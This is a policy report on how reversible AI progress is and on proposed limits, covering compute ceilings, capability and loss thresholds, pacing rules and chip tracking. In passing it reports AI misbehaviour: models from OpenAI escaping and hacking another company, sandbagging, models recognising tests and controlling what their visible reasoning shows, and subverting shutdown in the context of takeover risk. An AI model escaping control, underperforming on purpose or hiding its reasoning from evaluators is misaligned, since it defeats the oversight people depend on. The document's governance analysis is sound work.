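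Widely known methods rank below published weights in the table because someone with the methods and enough chips can train a better model, whereas someone with a copy of the weights has only that model and whatever they can make from it. For AI systems that can obtain computing power and copy themselves without help, Barnett cites a RAND report on extreme countermeasures, such as high-altitude electromagnetic pulses or an attempt to shut down the global internet. He doubts even these would be enough, because some data centres have shielding.

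The argument so far rests on reasoning about copies, chips and knowledge, with few measurements. This is enough to establish that deleting a file does not delete what people learned from it and that additional copies never make a search easier, but not how hard any row would be to reverse or how capable a model must be before the row matters. Weak models can't be recalled after publication either, but there is no need to recall them. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists as an open question how long a developer would take to make chips, build a data centre or reach a given capability from different starting points. Until someone has good estimates of those times, the order of the stages is better supported than any claim about how much harder one stage is to reverse than another.

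### One model's passage: Kimi K3

Kimi K3, a large model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, went through two of these stages in ten days. Until July 16, 2026, Moonshot could have reversed the project largely on its own by deleting the weights. That day it released the model through an app and began selling access, according to News Anyway's *Kimi K3 AI Model Rattles Markets and Splits Expert Opinion* (2026). Moonshot could still have withdrawn K3 after that, but customers were by then collecting its outputs.

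Outsiders could now test the model. On July 23 the British and American governments' AI institutes published a joint assessment of its hacking ability, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that K3 scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models. If the result had been alarming, other governments would have had three days to persuade Moonshot to change its plans.

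Moonshot published the weights of K3 on July 26, and two cloud companies offered the model to their customers the same day. The weights are about 1.56 terabytes and fit on a portable hard drive. Holding them in memory takes about twenty of Nvidia's H100 chips, which have 80 gigabytes each. An authority that wanted to stop people from using K3 would have to look for clusters of that size, which are hundreds of times smaller than the ones that train frontier models.

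By September K3 had dropped from third to ninth place in one ranking of models, and in November Moonshot published a stronger successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro. K3 therefore matters less than it did, but no one can withdraw it, because other people would still have their copies if Moonshot deleted its own.

### How far deletion sets rivals back

The same limit applies to closed models. After a deletion, the best capability still available is that of the most capable surviving model. A company that deletes its leading model does not set back a competitor with an equally good one. Even if every company with a closed model deleted it, capability would fall only to the level of the best open-weight model.

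Current figures show how small that fall might be. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared models on a common scale on December 3, 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points, and the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 337. A closed model had first reached Kimi's level 93 days earlier. If every copy of every closed model had been deleted on December 3, Kimi would have become the world's best model, and capability would have returned to the level of about September 1. If Kimi had disappeared as well, Amazon's open-weight model Ergo, with 323 points, would have kept capability at the level of early June, 177 days back.

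Other measures give somewhat longer gaps:

- Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found in May that the best open-weight models had been four months behind on average since January.
- Finke puts Chinese models around seven months behind American ones.
- Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that the Chinese lag could grow to nine months, because the United States had tightened access to chips and American companies had made distillation harder.

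Raschka adds that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models, in which case the true lag is longer than 93 days.

The gap also depends on the ability in question. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, put two open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier on hacking tasks, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. In October, a newer open-weight model was six to seven months behind on a different set of cyber tests, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. That is still within the range Amodei gave in May, when he said China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). The article presents Kimi K3's arrival ten weeks after his statement as a sign of how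 quickly a lead can shrink, but K3 had caught up mostly on other benchmarks. Deleting the closed models would thus set hacking ability back further than general ability.

These figures all measure how long ago the leaders were at the followers' current level. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, calls this the backward-looking gap and distinguishes it from the time the followers will need to reach today's frontier, which is a forecast. Neither number shows how long the leaders would take to recover from a deletion, because they would still have their chips, data, code and staff, and would know which experiments had worked.

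That knowledge could save them much of the effort. Epoch AI found that final training runs at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai used only a minority of the compute spent on research and development. The rest went to work such as experiments, many of which a developer would not have to repeat. A developer could also download the best open-weight model and improve it instead of starting from nothing. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* notes that developers could use post-training and run models more efficiently to make very fast progress without retraining from scratch.

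A simple formula for the recovery time is:

T = L × (1 − k) / s

Developers can regain a deleted model's level in L(1 − k)/s, where L is the time it originally took to get there from the surviving model's level, k is the share of that work they can skip, and s is their speed compared with the first time. If L is 93 days, k is one half and s is 1, they recover in about 47 days. If they have also installed enough chips to work 1.5 times as fast, they need 31 days. With the same k and s = 1, they would close a seven-month gap in three and a half months. The value of k is invented, and nobody has measured it.

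Some things would slow the recovery. Training a large model takes time even when its developers know how to do it, and careful post-training might not transfer smoothly to a new base model. The deleted models may also have been doing part of the research, which would push s below 1. Followers would lose the models they had been distilling. Still, if developers kept their chips and were free to use them, they would probably recover in weeks or months. Deletion would achieve much more if new training were also limited, because the lower starting point would then last.

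### Stages out of order

Real projects may not follow the order of the table. A developer can publish weights as soon as training ends, without selling access first. A spy can steal a saved copy of the model before training ends. Companies can sell a model while using it to build the next one, so the middle stages often happen at the same time.

Methods may be the clearest exception, because many of them spread before anyone installs the hardware for a particular model. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates that half of the past algorithmic improvements it catalogued would have been possible even if developers had been limited to eight H100 chips. Methods also do not stay secret for long. SemiAnalysis describes a repeating cycle in which one lab pulls ahead with an advance, and its competitors then work out what it did and catch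 up.

The last stage could also come early, if a sufficiently capable system escaped from the company that built it before anyone had stolen or published it. The escape that OpenAI disclosed in July makes this harder to dismiss, though a single escape is far short of a system maintaining itself indefinitely.

The table is therefore more useful as a checklist than as a sequence. The cost of going back depends on the hardest stage to reverse that a model has reached, whether or not it went through the others. A model stolen during training belongs in the same category as published models, even if its developer has never sold access and believes it holds the only copy. Because the cost may be high long before anyone knows it, any rule that takes effect only when a stage becomes visible has a serious weakness.

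### Who pays, and who has to agree

The ranking also depends on whose losses are counted. Dean Ball, a policy writer whose remarks Willison (2026) reposted in June, pointed out that developers recover a significant part of a frontier model's training cost in the first few months after release. Competitors then catch up and profits shrink. A developer therefore loses the most by giving up a model just before release, when it has paid for training but has not yet earned anything from the model. Withdrawing the same model a year later might cost the developer little.

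The cost to everyone else moves in the opposite direction. Hardly anyone outside the company would miss a model they had never used, but a published one may be running in thousands of businesses, many of which chose it because it was cheap. AISI estimated that one long simulated cyberattack cost about $85 to run on either of two Anthropic models, $46 on the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 on DeepSeek V4-Pro, which did not get as far. Governments that tried to remove such models would be raising prices for people who had done nothing wrong and searching their computers.

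The number of parties who have to agree matters as much as the money. In an essay on restraint, Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic, separates what one developer can do alone from what several have to do together. A leading developer can "burn" its lead without anyone's permission by slowing down until others have nearly caught up. But the time it gains is limited to the length of its lead, which by the measures above is three to nine months for American companies over Chinese ones. Qian asked people in Washington how large the lead would have to be before they were comfortable slowing down, and none had a clear answer.

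A longer halt needs an agreement, and Carlsmith thinks the incentives may be better than the usual comparison with a prisoner's dilemma implies. In his example, the chance of human extinction is 50% if a country builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. A country that expects its rival to rush has good reason to rush too. But if the rival is holding back, rushing raises the risk from 10% to 50%, so the country may well prefer to hold back as well. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. The percentages are only illustrative, and a government that doesn't believe in the danger would rush anyway. For governments that do believe in it, the example implies that evidence of a rival's restraint is very valuable. That evidence is easiest to obtain while the chips are in a few large data centres and the weights have not spread.

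### A point of no return, or a gradual rise?

People who warn of a closing window often imply that restraint becomes impossible after a particular moment. Publishing a model's weights looks like such a moment, and for K3 the date is known. AISI notes that once a developer releases the weights, it permanently loses the ability to monitor users, update safeguards or withdraw the model.

Other changes happen gradually and have no specific date. Chips spread to more countries, methods improve, and businesses come to depend on AI. Policing a given level of capability also gets harder after publication, because smaller models reach the same level. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models that run on consumer hardware matched frontier performance within a year. Barnett writes that there are no clear points of no return, despite the title he chose. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many,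 or how to measure whether a system is capable enough to set off dangerous development by itself.

A gradual change can also look sudden from outside. Suppose, for illustration, that each copy of a model has a 1% chance of surviving an attempt to delete it, independently of the others. With n copies, the chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 10% for ten copies, 63% for a hundred and over 99.99% for a thousand. Each added copy changes the odds only slightly, but as the number grows from ten to a thousand, deletion goes from likely to succeed to almost certain to fail.

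The two views are compatible because publishing a model makes only that model's capabilities, and anything weaker, irreversible. The lowest level to which AI could be reversed can therefore rise but not fall. After K3.1 Pro, a return to the AI of 2023 is no longer possible, but its publication does not rule out a halt at about today's level.

If going back became harder only at sharp points, a government could wait and forbid particular acts, such as publishing models above some level of capability. But if it mostly gets harder gradually, or if no one can see the sharp points until someone has passed them, waiting for a clear signal is a mistake. Barnett draws that conclusion, though he does not yet recommend a halt. He wants governments to track existing chips, keep chip production concentrated in a few places and pay for better monitoring, which would all cost relatively little if the danger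 turned out to be further away than he thinks.

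## Proposed limits: training compute, capability, time to danger and pace

A government that won't wait for a clear signal has to choose a stopping point in advance, and published proposals base that point on different measures. Some limit the compute used to train a model. Others limit what the model can do, how quickly someone could develop a dangerous model from it, or how soon developers may use it to build the next one.

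### Training compute

Scher and colleagues' draft agreement would prohibit new training runs that use more than 10^24 FLOP in total. Developers would need approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and inspectors would monitor those runs. Anyone could carry out smaller runs freely.

The ceiling is low by current standards. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24, so both would have exceeded it. The MIRI team chose a low number because nobody knows what scale of training produces dangerous capabilities, and because a ceiling set too high could do enormous harm. They also expected algorithms to improve before any agreement came into force.

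In the monitored band, inspectors would check each training run's method as well as its size. Developers could use only approved techniques, perhaps from a published list, and an unfamiliar algorithm would be evidence that someone had done prohibited research.

The agreement would also forbid anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents (the computing capacity of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025) outside monitored facilities. If an H100 does about 5 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training, 16 of them need about four years to reach 10^24 FLOP, but only two weeks to reach 10^22. The owner of a small legal cluster could therefore secretly carry out a run that needed approval, but would have to pool many such clusters to carry out a prohibited one in a reasonable time.

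Post-training is harder to limit. The ceiling applies to total training FLOP, so a developer who starts from scratch gains no room by moving work from pre-training to post-training. But any such ceiling needs a rule for models that already exist. Suppose a developer takes an open-weight model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP and adds 5 × 10^23 FLOP of further training. If inspectors count all the compute ever used to train the model, this is a violation, and so is almost any adjustment to a recent model, even a harmless one. If they count only the new training, it is a monitored run, and the developer can apply to do another the next month.

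The first way of counting is safer, but the second would preserve more of the ordinary uses the agreement is meant to protect. The choice matters more now that, by SemiAnalysis's estimate, post-training takes up over half of the leading companies' compute. Scher and colleagues warn that an invention making much better use of fine-tuning or inference would be a major risk to their agreement.

Existing law sets a much higher threshold. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier developers, uses 10^26 FLOP. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 were trained with less compute than that, including some that advanced the frontier, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. McCandlish added that, because of the threshold, the rules did not cover the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's escaped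 models hacked another company. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 FLOP since June.

Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that such laws assume capability comes from ever larger pre-training. He thought gains from pre-training might be stalling, which has not happened, but he was right that the laws would miss capability gained in other ways. A ceiling of 10^24 would probably still cover all of this year's frontier models, though better algorithms would make it less effective within a few years.

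### Capability

Amodei would rather limit capability directly. Under his proposal, regulators would block the training or deployment of a model that passed a set capability level without a matching improvement in safety. Diario TI reports that a qualified agency such as CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, would set the levels, and that his essay does not specify them. Government agencies or licensed companies would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security.

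The rule improves on a compute ceiling because it would apply however the developer had made the model, and would relax as safety methods improved. But it needs a scale for capability, a scale for safety and an agreed way of matching them, and nobody has a good scale for safety. According to Common Dreams, the researchers Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield argue that regulators cannot reliably determine how dangerous a model will be, so companies might carry on as before with official approval.

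The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz has a similar worry about the risk reports that regulators would rely on. He doesn't know how to specify a report that an unwilling company couldn't game. He notes that Anthropic already keeps one safety framework for California's law and another for its own use.

#### The Sanders–Casar bill

A September 2026 bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had rules and a review process in place. A company that broke the law could face forced dissolution, and a person up to 20 years in prison.

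The definition in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an official one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, includes any system that matches or exceeds human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. A court could plausibly find that models already on sale meet this definition. Their press release, which appears in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, uses a much narrower definition, a system that exceeds humans in most domains. Both documents also include systems capable of disempowering humanity, and neither mentions a test or a score.

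The bill also covers "precursor" traits, which are dangerous abilities that a system might have well before it was superintelligent. The sponsors' examples of dangerous abilities include subverting shutdown commands, carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks, helping to develop biochemical weapons, and taking over the development of new AI from humans. The department would supervise the removal of such abilities.

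These traits are easier to test than superintelligence, since an evaluator can order a model to shut down and watch what happens. But most come in degrees, and the bill's sponsors would need to say how much hacking skill is too much. On a strict reading, frontier models already have that trait. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* lists break-ins by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta among the reasons Sanders' office gave for the bill. In September 2026, the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* described the bill as unlikely to pass Congress.

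#### Pretraining loss as a common scale

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a more exact measure in November. Labs would adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and would not cross each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Pretraining loss is a measure of how badly a model predicts text:

L = −(1/N) Σ ln p(x_i)

Here p(x_i) is the probability the model gave to the *i*-th piece of text before seeing it, and N is the number of pieces. A model that always gave the correct piece a probability of one half would have a loss of ln 2, or 0.69. Better models have lower losses. Perplexity, the name OpenAI uses, is e^L.

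Loss has an advantage over FLOP as a measure because it also falls when algorithms improve. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a commentator from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, who thinks loss is much better than compute for this reason. Developers also know the loss before post-training starts, so a limit on loss could take effect early.

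Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), replied in December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which welcomed the idea but pointed out that loss does not measure anything a model learns in reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error part of post-training. The figures for four older OpenAI models, reported in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, show how much this matters. The last column is Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

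| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability after all training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was 12 points more capable. Kaplan also objects that companies could change their training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed as strong, at almost no cost, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). Or they could put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

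Kaplan would therefore track loss together with capability after training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. That is probably more accurate, but a rival government would have to check four measurements instead of one.

#### Models that recognise tests

Post-training scores have their own weakness because they depend on how a model behaves during a test. To counter sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), the AI Futures Project proposes that auditors briefly retrain the model. This shows what the model can do, but it is much less useful for finding out how the model would behave if it thought nobody was watching.

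Anthropic's larger models get lower misalignment scores on its automated tests, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. But Kaplan cautions that models have also become more aware of being tested, and nobody knows how much of the improvement comes from that. Evaluators also read models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling what appears there when asked to.

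This is a more serious problem for Amodei's rule than for a plain ceiling on capability. His rule lets a developer pass the ceiling by showing that the model is safe, and a model that recognizes when it is being tested could distort that evidence.

### Time to danger

As with enriched uranium, a limit set close to the dangerous level leaves other governments little time to react. A September 2026 proposal therefore borrows the central idea of the Iran nuclear deal. Governments would cap capability at a level from which a skilled, well-funded team would need at least two to three years to build a dangerous system. The proposal counts a system as dangerous if it can improve itself without human involvement or help people carry out biological attacks. Its author would accept one year of real warning, about the interval between many institutions' top-level meetings, but asks for two or three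 because the estimates are so uncertain.

The permitted level could go down as well as up. If someone leaked a method that made training 20% more efficient, the authority might order the deletion of the most capable permitted model and return to the previous one. If someone published the weights of a model above the permitted level, deletion would be useless, so the authority would cut the number of chips anyone could hold. Governments might also allow a weaker model with twice as many chips, or a stronger one with half as many, and get about the same breakout time.

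The proposal's author guesses that full recursive self-improvement is one to two years away, and wants companies to destroy the weights of GPT-6 and some of Anthropic's strongest models. If it is 18 months away, the middle of that range, deleting every closed model would add at most three months by Raschka's general measure, for a total of 21. To stretch that to the three-year target, governments would also have to slow progress to 58% of its current speed.

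Limits on chips alone might not achieve that. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out that each step up in capability takes a multiple of the compute needed for the last, so a company that gives up half its compute loses less than half its progress. Scher and colleagues at MIRI acknowledge the same difficulty in their plan, which leaves existing chips running. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild, but the team preferred to keep the chips for safe uses and rely on detection and enforcement.

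Breakout may also take longer than current progress implies. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. A developer violating a halt would have no leader to learn from, so an estimate based on how quickly Chinese companies catch up today would be too short, unless AI were doing enough of the research to make up the difference.

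Nobody can settle these questions by measurement. Scher and colleagues at MIRI cite independent experts whose median forecasts for automated AI research range from 2028 to 2033, three to eight years after the team wrote in 2025. If estimates can be wrong by a factor of *f*, a government that wants one year of warning has to aim for *f* years. The September proposal assumes that *f* is at most three. If *f* is five, governments would have to aim for five years, and perhaps no current frontier model could stay in use.

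Inspectors could check some of the inputs, such as the number of chips and the test scores of permitted models, but not the forecast that connects those inputs to a date. A government that wanted to keep a powerful model could simply cite one of the many credible forecasters with longer timelines. The breakout target is still useful for deciding where to set a simpler limit, because governments must consider how long they would need to respond.

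### Pace

Rules on pace limit how quickly developers can advance AI capabilities without capping how far they can go. Amodei proposes that a company wait an initial 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to advance its next frontier models, though it could use the model for safety work during the wait. A qualified agency could extend this period. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

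If every new model has to wait 90 days before it can help develop the next, companies can complete at most four such cycles a year, or six if the wait is 60 days. This would greatly slow a process that might otherwise produce a new generation every week, but it would hardly affect a company that already takes several months over each model. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI makes roughly this complaint in Common Dreams, arguing that the waits are too short and that nothing in the proposal would stop progress from accelerating well beyond its present rate.

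The wording also leaves room for evasion. A company could release a series of small improvements, none of them "much more capable" than the last, or use an unfinished version of a model for research before the countdown started. The safety exemption is even harder to enforce. Tech Trenches objects that under Anthropic's own rule, the company itself decides which work counts as safety. An outside evaluator with access to the records could check some of those decisions, but would still need a definition of safety work.

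#### Shares of compute

The AI Futures Project would limit how much compute companies use for research. Companies would have to spend at least 70% of their compute on serving outside customers and 25% on published safety work, leaving 5% for improving capabilities. Auditors with the same access as a senior employee would check that the customers were real. Companies could not buy AI-generated data from outsiders or train on their customers' data, because either would let compute spent on customers contribute to research.

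Publication is meant to solve the problem of telling safety research from capabilities research. A company that used its safety share for capabilities work would pay for all of it and then have to give the results to its competitors. Researchers might, however, avoid experimenting on their best models if doing so would reveal how those models work. The AI Futures Project would start with a share of about 5%, allow some redactions, and raise the share to 25% only if the published work seemed to improve safety without improving capabilities much. It assumes in its modelling that the safety share still helps capabilities as much as an extra 5% of compute would.

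Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, thinks limits on inputs are popular because they are easy to measure and agree to, but that they are also fairly easy to game. A limit also depends on what counts as improving capabilities. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, note that the most robust definition would include everything an AI company does. They propose a narrower one so that companies can still do safety work and serve customers, and would rather count some harmless work as capabilities work than let capabilities research through under another name. They largely ignore activities that use little compute.

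Even an honest company might slow down less than the percentages suggest. Suppose it cuts the effective share of its compute that goes to capabilities from half to a tenth, counting safety research that also helps capabilities. Capabilities work then has a fifth of the compute it had before. If the company's total compute doubles every six months, as the compute in the largest training runs has done, the compute for capabilities returns to its old level in about 14 months and then keeps growing as fast as before. This calculation leaves out AI systems that do research themselves, but it suggests that a fixed share delays capabilities work once rather than slowing it permanently, so governments would have to keep tightening the limit.

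#### Older models for research

As an alternative to compute shares, the AI Futures Project suggests letting companies do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. Like Amodei's wait, this would delay the use of each new model, but for three to four times as long. The public would usually get a model before its developer could use it for research, and a model capable of sabotaging its successor's training would have fewer chances to do so.

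The nine-month rule restricts researchers more when progress is faster. Epoch AI found that frontier models had gained about 15 points a year on its index since April 2024. At that rate, a nine-month-old model is about 11 points behind the newest. If progress were four times as fast, the rule would hold researchers back by 45 points. People who doubt that AI will speed up its own development could therefore accept the rule expecting it to restrict them little, while those who fear a sudden acceleration would get most of their protection when they needed it. In the AI Futures Project's modelling, by contrast, compute shares add most of their extra time at lower capability levels.

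Auditors would have to judge from a model's activity whether it was doing AI research. The AI Futures Project thinks they could do this after some practice. It would prefer to exempt testing, monitoring and safety work, but would drop the exemptions if companies abused them.

#### A cap on risk

The last option is to cap the risk of existential catastrophe from each company, based on a weighted average of independent assessors' estimates. The AI Futures Project gives an example maximum of about 1% per company per month. That is very high compared with aviation, where the US regulator allows a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

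The cap of 1% per company per month assumes that an unrestrained race would carry a 75% risk of an irreversible AI takeover, and that the United States could reduce this to around 40% without falling behind China. Three companies that each ran a 1% risk every month for 18 months would together reach 1 − 0.99^54, or 42%. If they took three years at the same monthly risk, the total would be 66%. Because companies could comply every month and still accumulate more risk by going slowly, a monthly cap needs to fall over time or come with a limit on total risk.

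Under the cap, a company could earn permission to continue by using a safer design or withdrawing a model that had misbehaved. None of the simpler rules would reward either step. But the cap also gives a hostile government more scope to punish a company it dislikes than a compute share would, because a compute share applies to everyone.

### One model under every limit

A hypothetical case illustrates the differences. A company with 100,000 H100-equivalents finishes a model on December 1, 2026. It used 2 × 10^25 FLOP for pre-training and 4 × 10^25 for post-training. The model's pre-training loss is the same as its predecessor's, but after all training it scores 12 points higher and exceeds the agency's level for hacking. The company says better monitoring makes up for this. One group of forecasters thinks a skilled team could get from this model to a dangerous one in 12 months, and another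 says 36. Three assessors put the company's monthly risk at 0.5%, 1% and 3%.

| Limit | Result |
|---|---|
| Ban above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited, at 60 times the ceiling |
| Oversight from 10^26 FLOP | Not covered |
| Oversight from 10^25 FLOP | Covered |
| Pretraining loss no lower than the predecessor's | Allowed |
| Capability level with matching safety | Blocked, unless the agency accepts the new monitoring |
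| Sanders–Casar bill | Development paused; prohibited outright under the wider definition |
| Breakout time of at least two years | Prohibited on the first forecast, allowed on the second |
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | May help build its successor from January 30 or March 1, 2027 |
| Nine-month rule | May help with AI research from September 1, 2027 |
| 5% of compute for capabilities | Allowed, but training would have taken about nine months instead of two weeks |
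| Risk of at most 1% a month | Over the limit, with an average of 1.5% |

Some of these limits give different results only because their numbers differ. The three compute limits would give the same result for this model if lawmakers chose the same FLOP figure. The loss limit and the capability level would give different results whatever numbers were chosen, because the company made its gains in post-training. The results for breakout time and assessed risk depend on whom the government asks. Without the most pessimistic assessor, the average risk would be 0.75% and the company could continue.

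The rules on pace affect reversal differently from the other limits. Under either delay, the company could start selling the model the day it finished testing, and competitors could start distilling it. By March the company might be free to use it for research, and imitations might already exist in several countries. If the first group of forecasters was right, the delay would have used up a quarter of the available time without making the model any easier to withdraw.

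Suppose a competitor trains a smaller model on the first one's outputs, using 8 × 10^23 FLOP, and gets nearly the same scores. If inspectors count only the smaller model's own training, it falls below the 10^24 ceiling, so it needs approval but is not banned. A government that relied on compute alone could therefore miss it. A capability rule would treat the two models almost identically, but a government that relied on tests alone would have to trust the results for both.

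The limits could work better together. Leicht recommends combining restrictions on inputs, safety standards and speed limits, in sequence. Governments that distrust each other could sensibly enforce a compute ceiling, which inspectors can check from outside, and use capability tests and breakout estimates to decide when to lower it. They would have to agree beforehand on who could lower it and on what evidence, because if a model failed a test, the government whose company built it would have a strong incentive to dispute the result.

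## Engineering analyses: counting chips and detecting large training runs

To enforce a ceiling on training compute, inspectors must know where the chips are and what they are being used for. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide the work into three tasks: finding the chips that already exist, tracking new ones from the factory, and making sure chips in monitored data centres aren't used for prohibited work. They think the search for existing chips is the most likely to fail.

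### Building the inventory

A verifier could start by looking for data centres or tracing chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracing chips. Few companies make them, and a secret data centre may be hard to spot. Developers may also learn to train one model across many sites, in which case no single building would stand out.

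New chips are the easier ones to count. ASML is the only company that makes the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, and three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. MIRI's draft agreement would have inspectors follow each chip from fabrication through testing, packaging and assembly to installation at a declared facility. Any factory they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that China has an emerging supply chain of its own, so inspectors would need access to factories there too.

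For existing chips, the draft gives each country 120 days to submit a register of every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents, listing the chips' location, type, number, serial numbers and network connections. Countries would update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors had certified that they had been destroyed, so an owner could not report working chips as broken and keep them.

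Authorities would compare these declarations with the sales records of chip makers, server companies and distributors, interview the people who build and maintain data centres, and visit suspicious sites. Under the plan, clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents would be registered on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. By the plan's estimate, registering the smallest clusters would take until the second year, well past the draft's deadline.

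Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every serial number. If 1% of the chips listed at a site are missing or fake, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.99^300). At a site that lists 100,000 chips, 1% is 1,000 chips. If only 80 were missing or fake, the same sample would have a 21% chance of including one, and inspectors would need to check about 3,700 chips to raise that to 95%. They would also have to visit several sites at once, in case the owner was moving the same chips from one to another.

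### How many chips exist, and who has them

There is no official count of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how the group estimates the number of Nvidia chips by dividing the company's quarterly AI hardware revenue among chip models, then using estimated prices to work out how many of each were sold. The group compares the result with Nvidia's statement that it had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million of the newer Blackwell chips by October 2025.

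In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world total of AI chips, from all makers, at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. Koopmanschap and Barten use a later Epoch figure of 20.2 million, for chips acquired by the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. Figures in Voronoi's *Ranked* imply that companies shipped 4.5 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025. If sales kept growing at Epoch's rate, companies shipped another 22 million or so in the first nine months of 2026, bringing the total to about 42 million. This is only an extrapolation, but it suggests that an inventory nine months out of date would miss half the world's chips.

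Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so declarations from these five companies would cover most of it. Epoch AI also estimates that 72% of the compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

The rest would take much more work. Epoch traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million to a named company. It attributed 1.1 million of the other 4.5 million to China and 3.4 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these, leaving around a million unaccounted for. That number is uncertain. In April 2026, according to its *Changelog*, Epoch AI cut its world total by about a million H100-equivalents because it had counted some of Oracle's chips twice. An inspectorate with access to the sellers' books should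 get a more accurate count.

Inspectors can know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. By September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* had mapped 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. The earlier data that Koopmanschap and Barten used covered only 15%. The increase shows that a small research group can locate a large share of AI compute from public sources.

### Smuggled chips

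The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but smugglers have supplied many. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world's AI compute and a third of China's.

Epoch estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways. It started with the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that indictments and press investigations allege went missing or were diverted, then adjusted for false allegations, chips that never arrived, and smuggling that nobody noticed, which gave about 530,000. It also multiplied the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each might sell, which gave about 700,000. Both results depend on guesses, which makes their agreement less reassuring. For instance, Epoch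 assumes that between 10% and 80% of diverted chips become known. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, close to Epoch's 169,000 for that year, but the two estimates aren't fully independent because Epoch based part of its method on the CNAS model.

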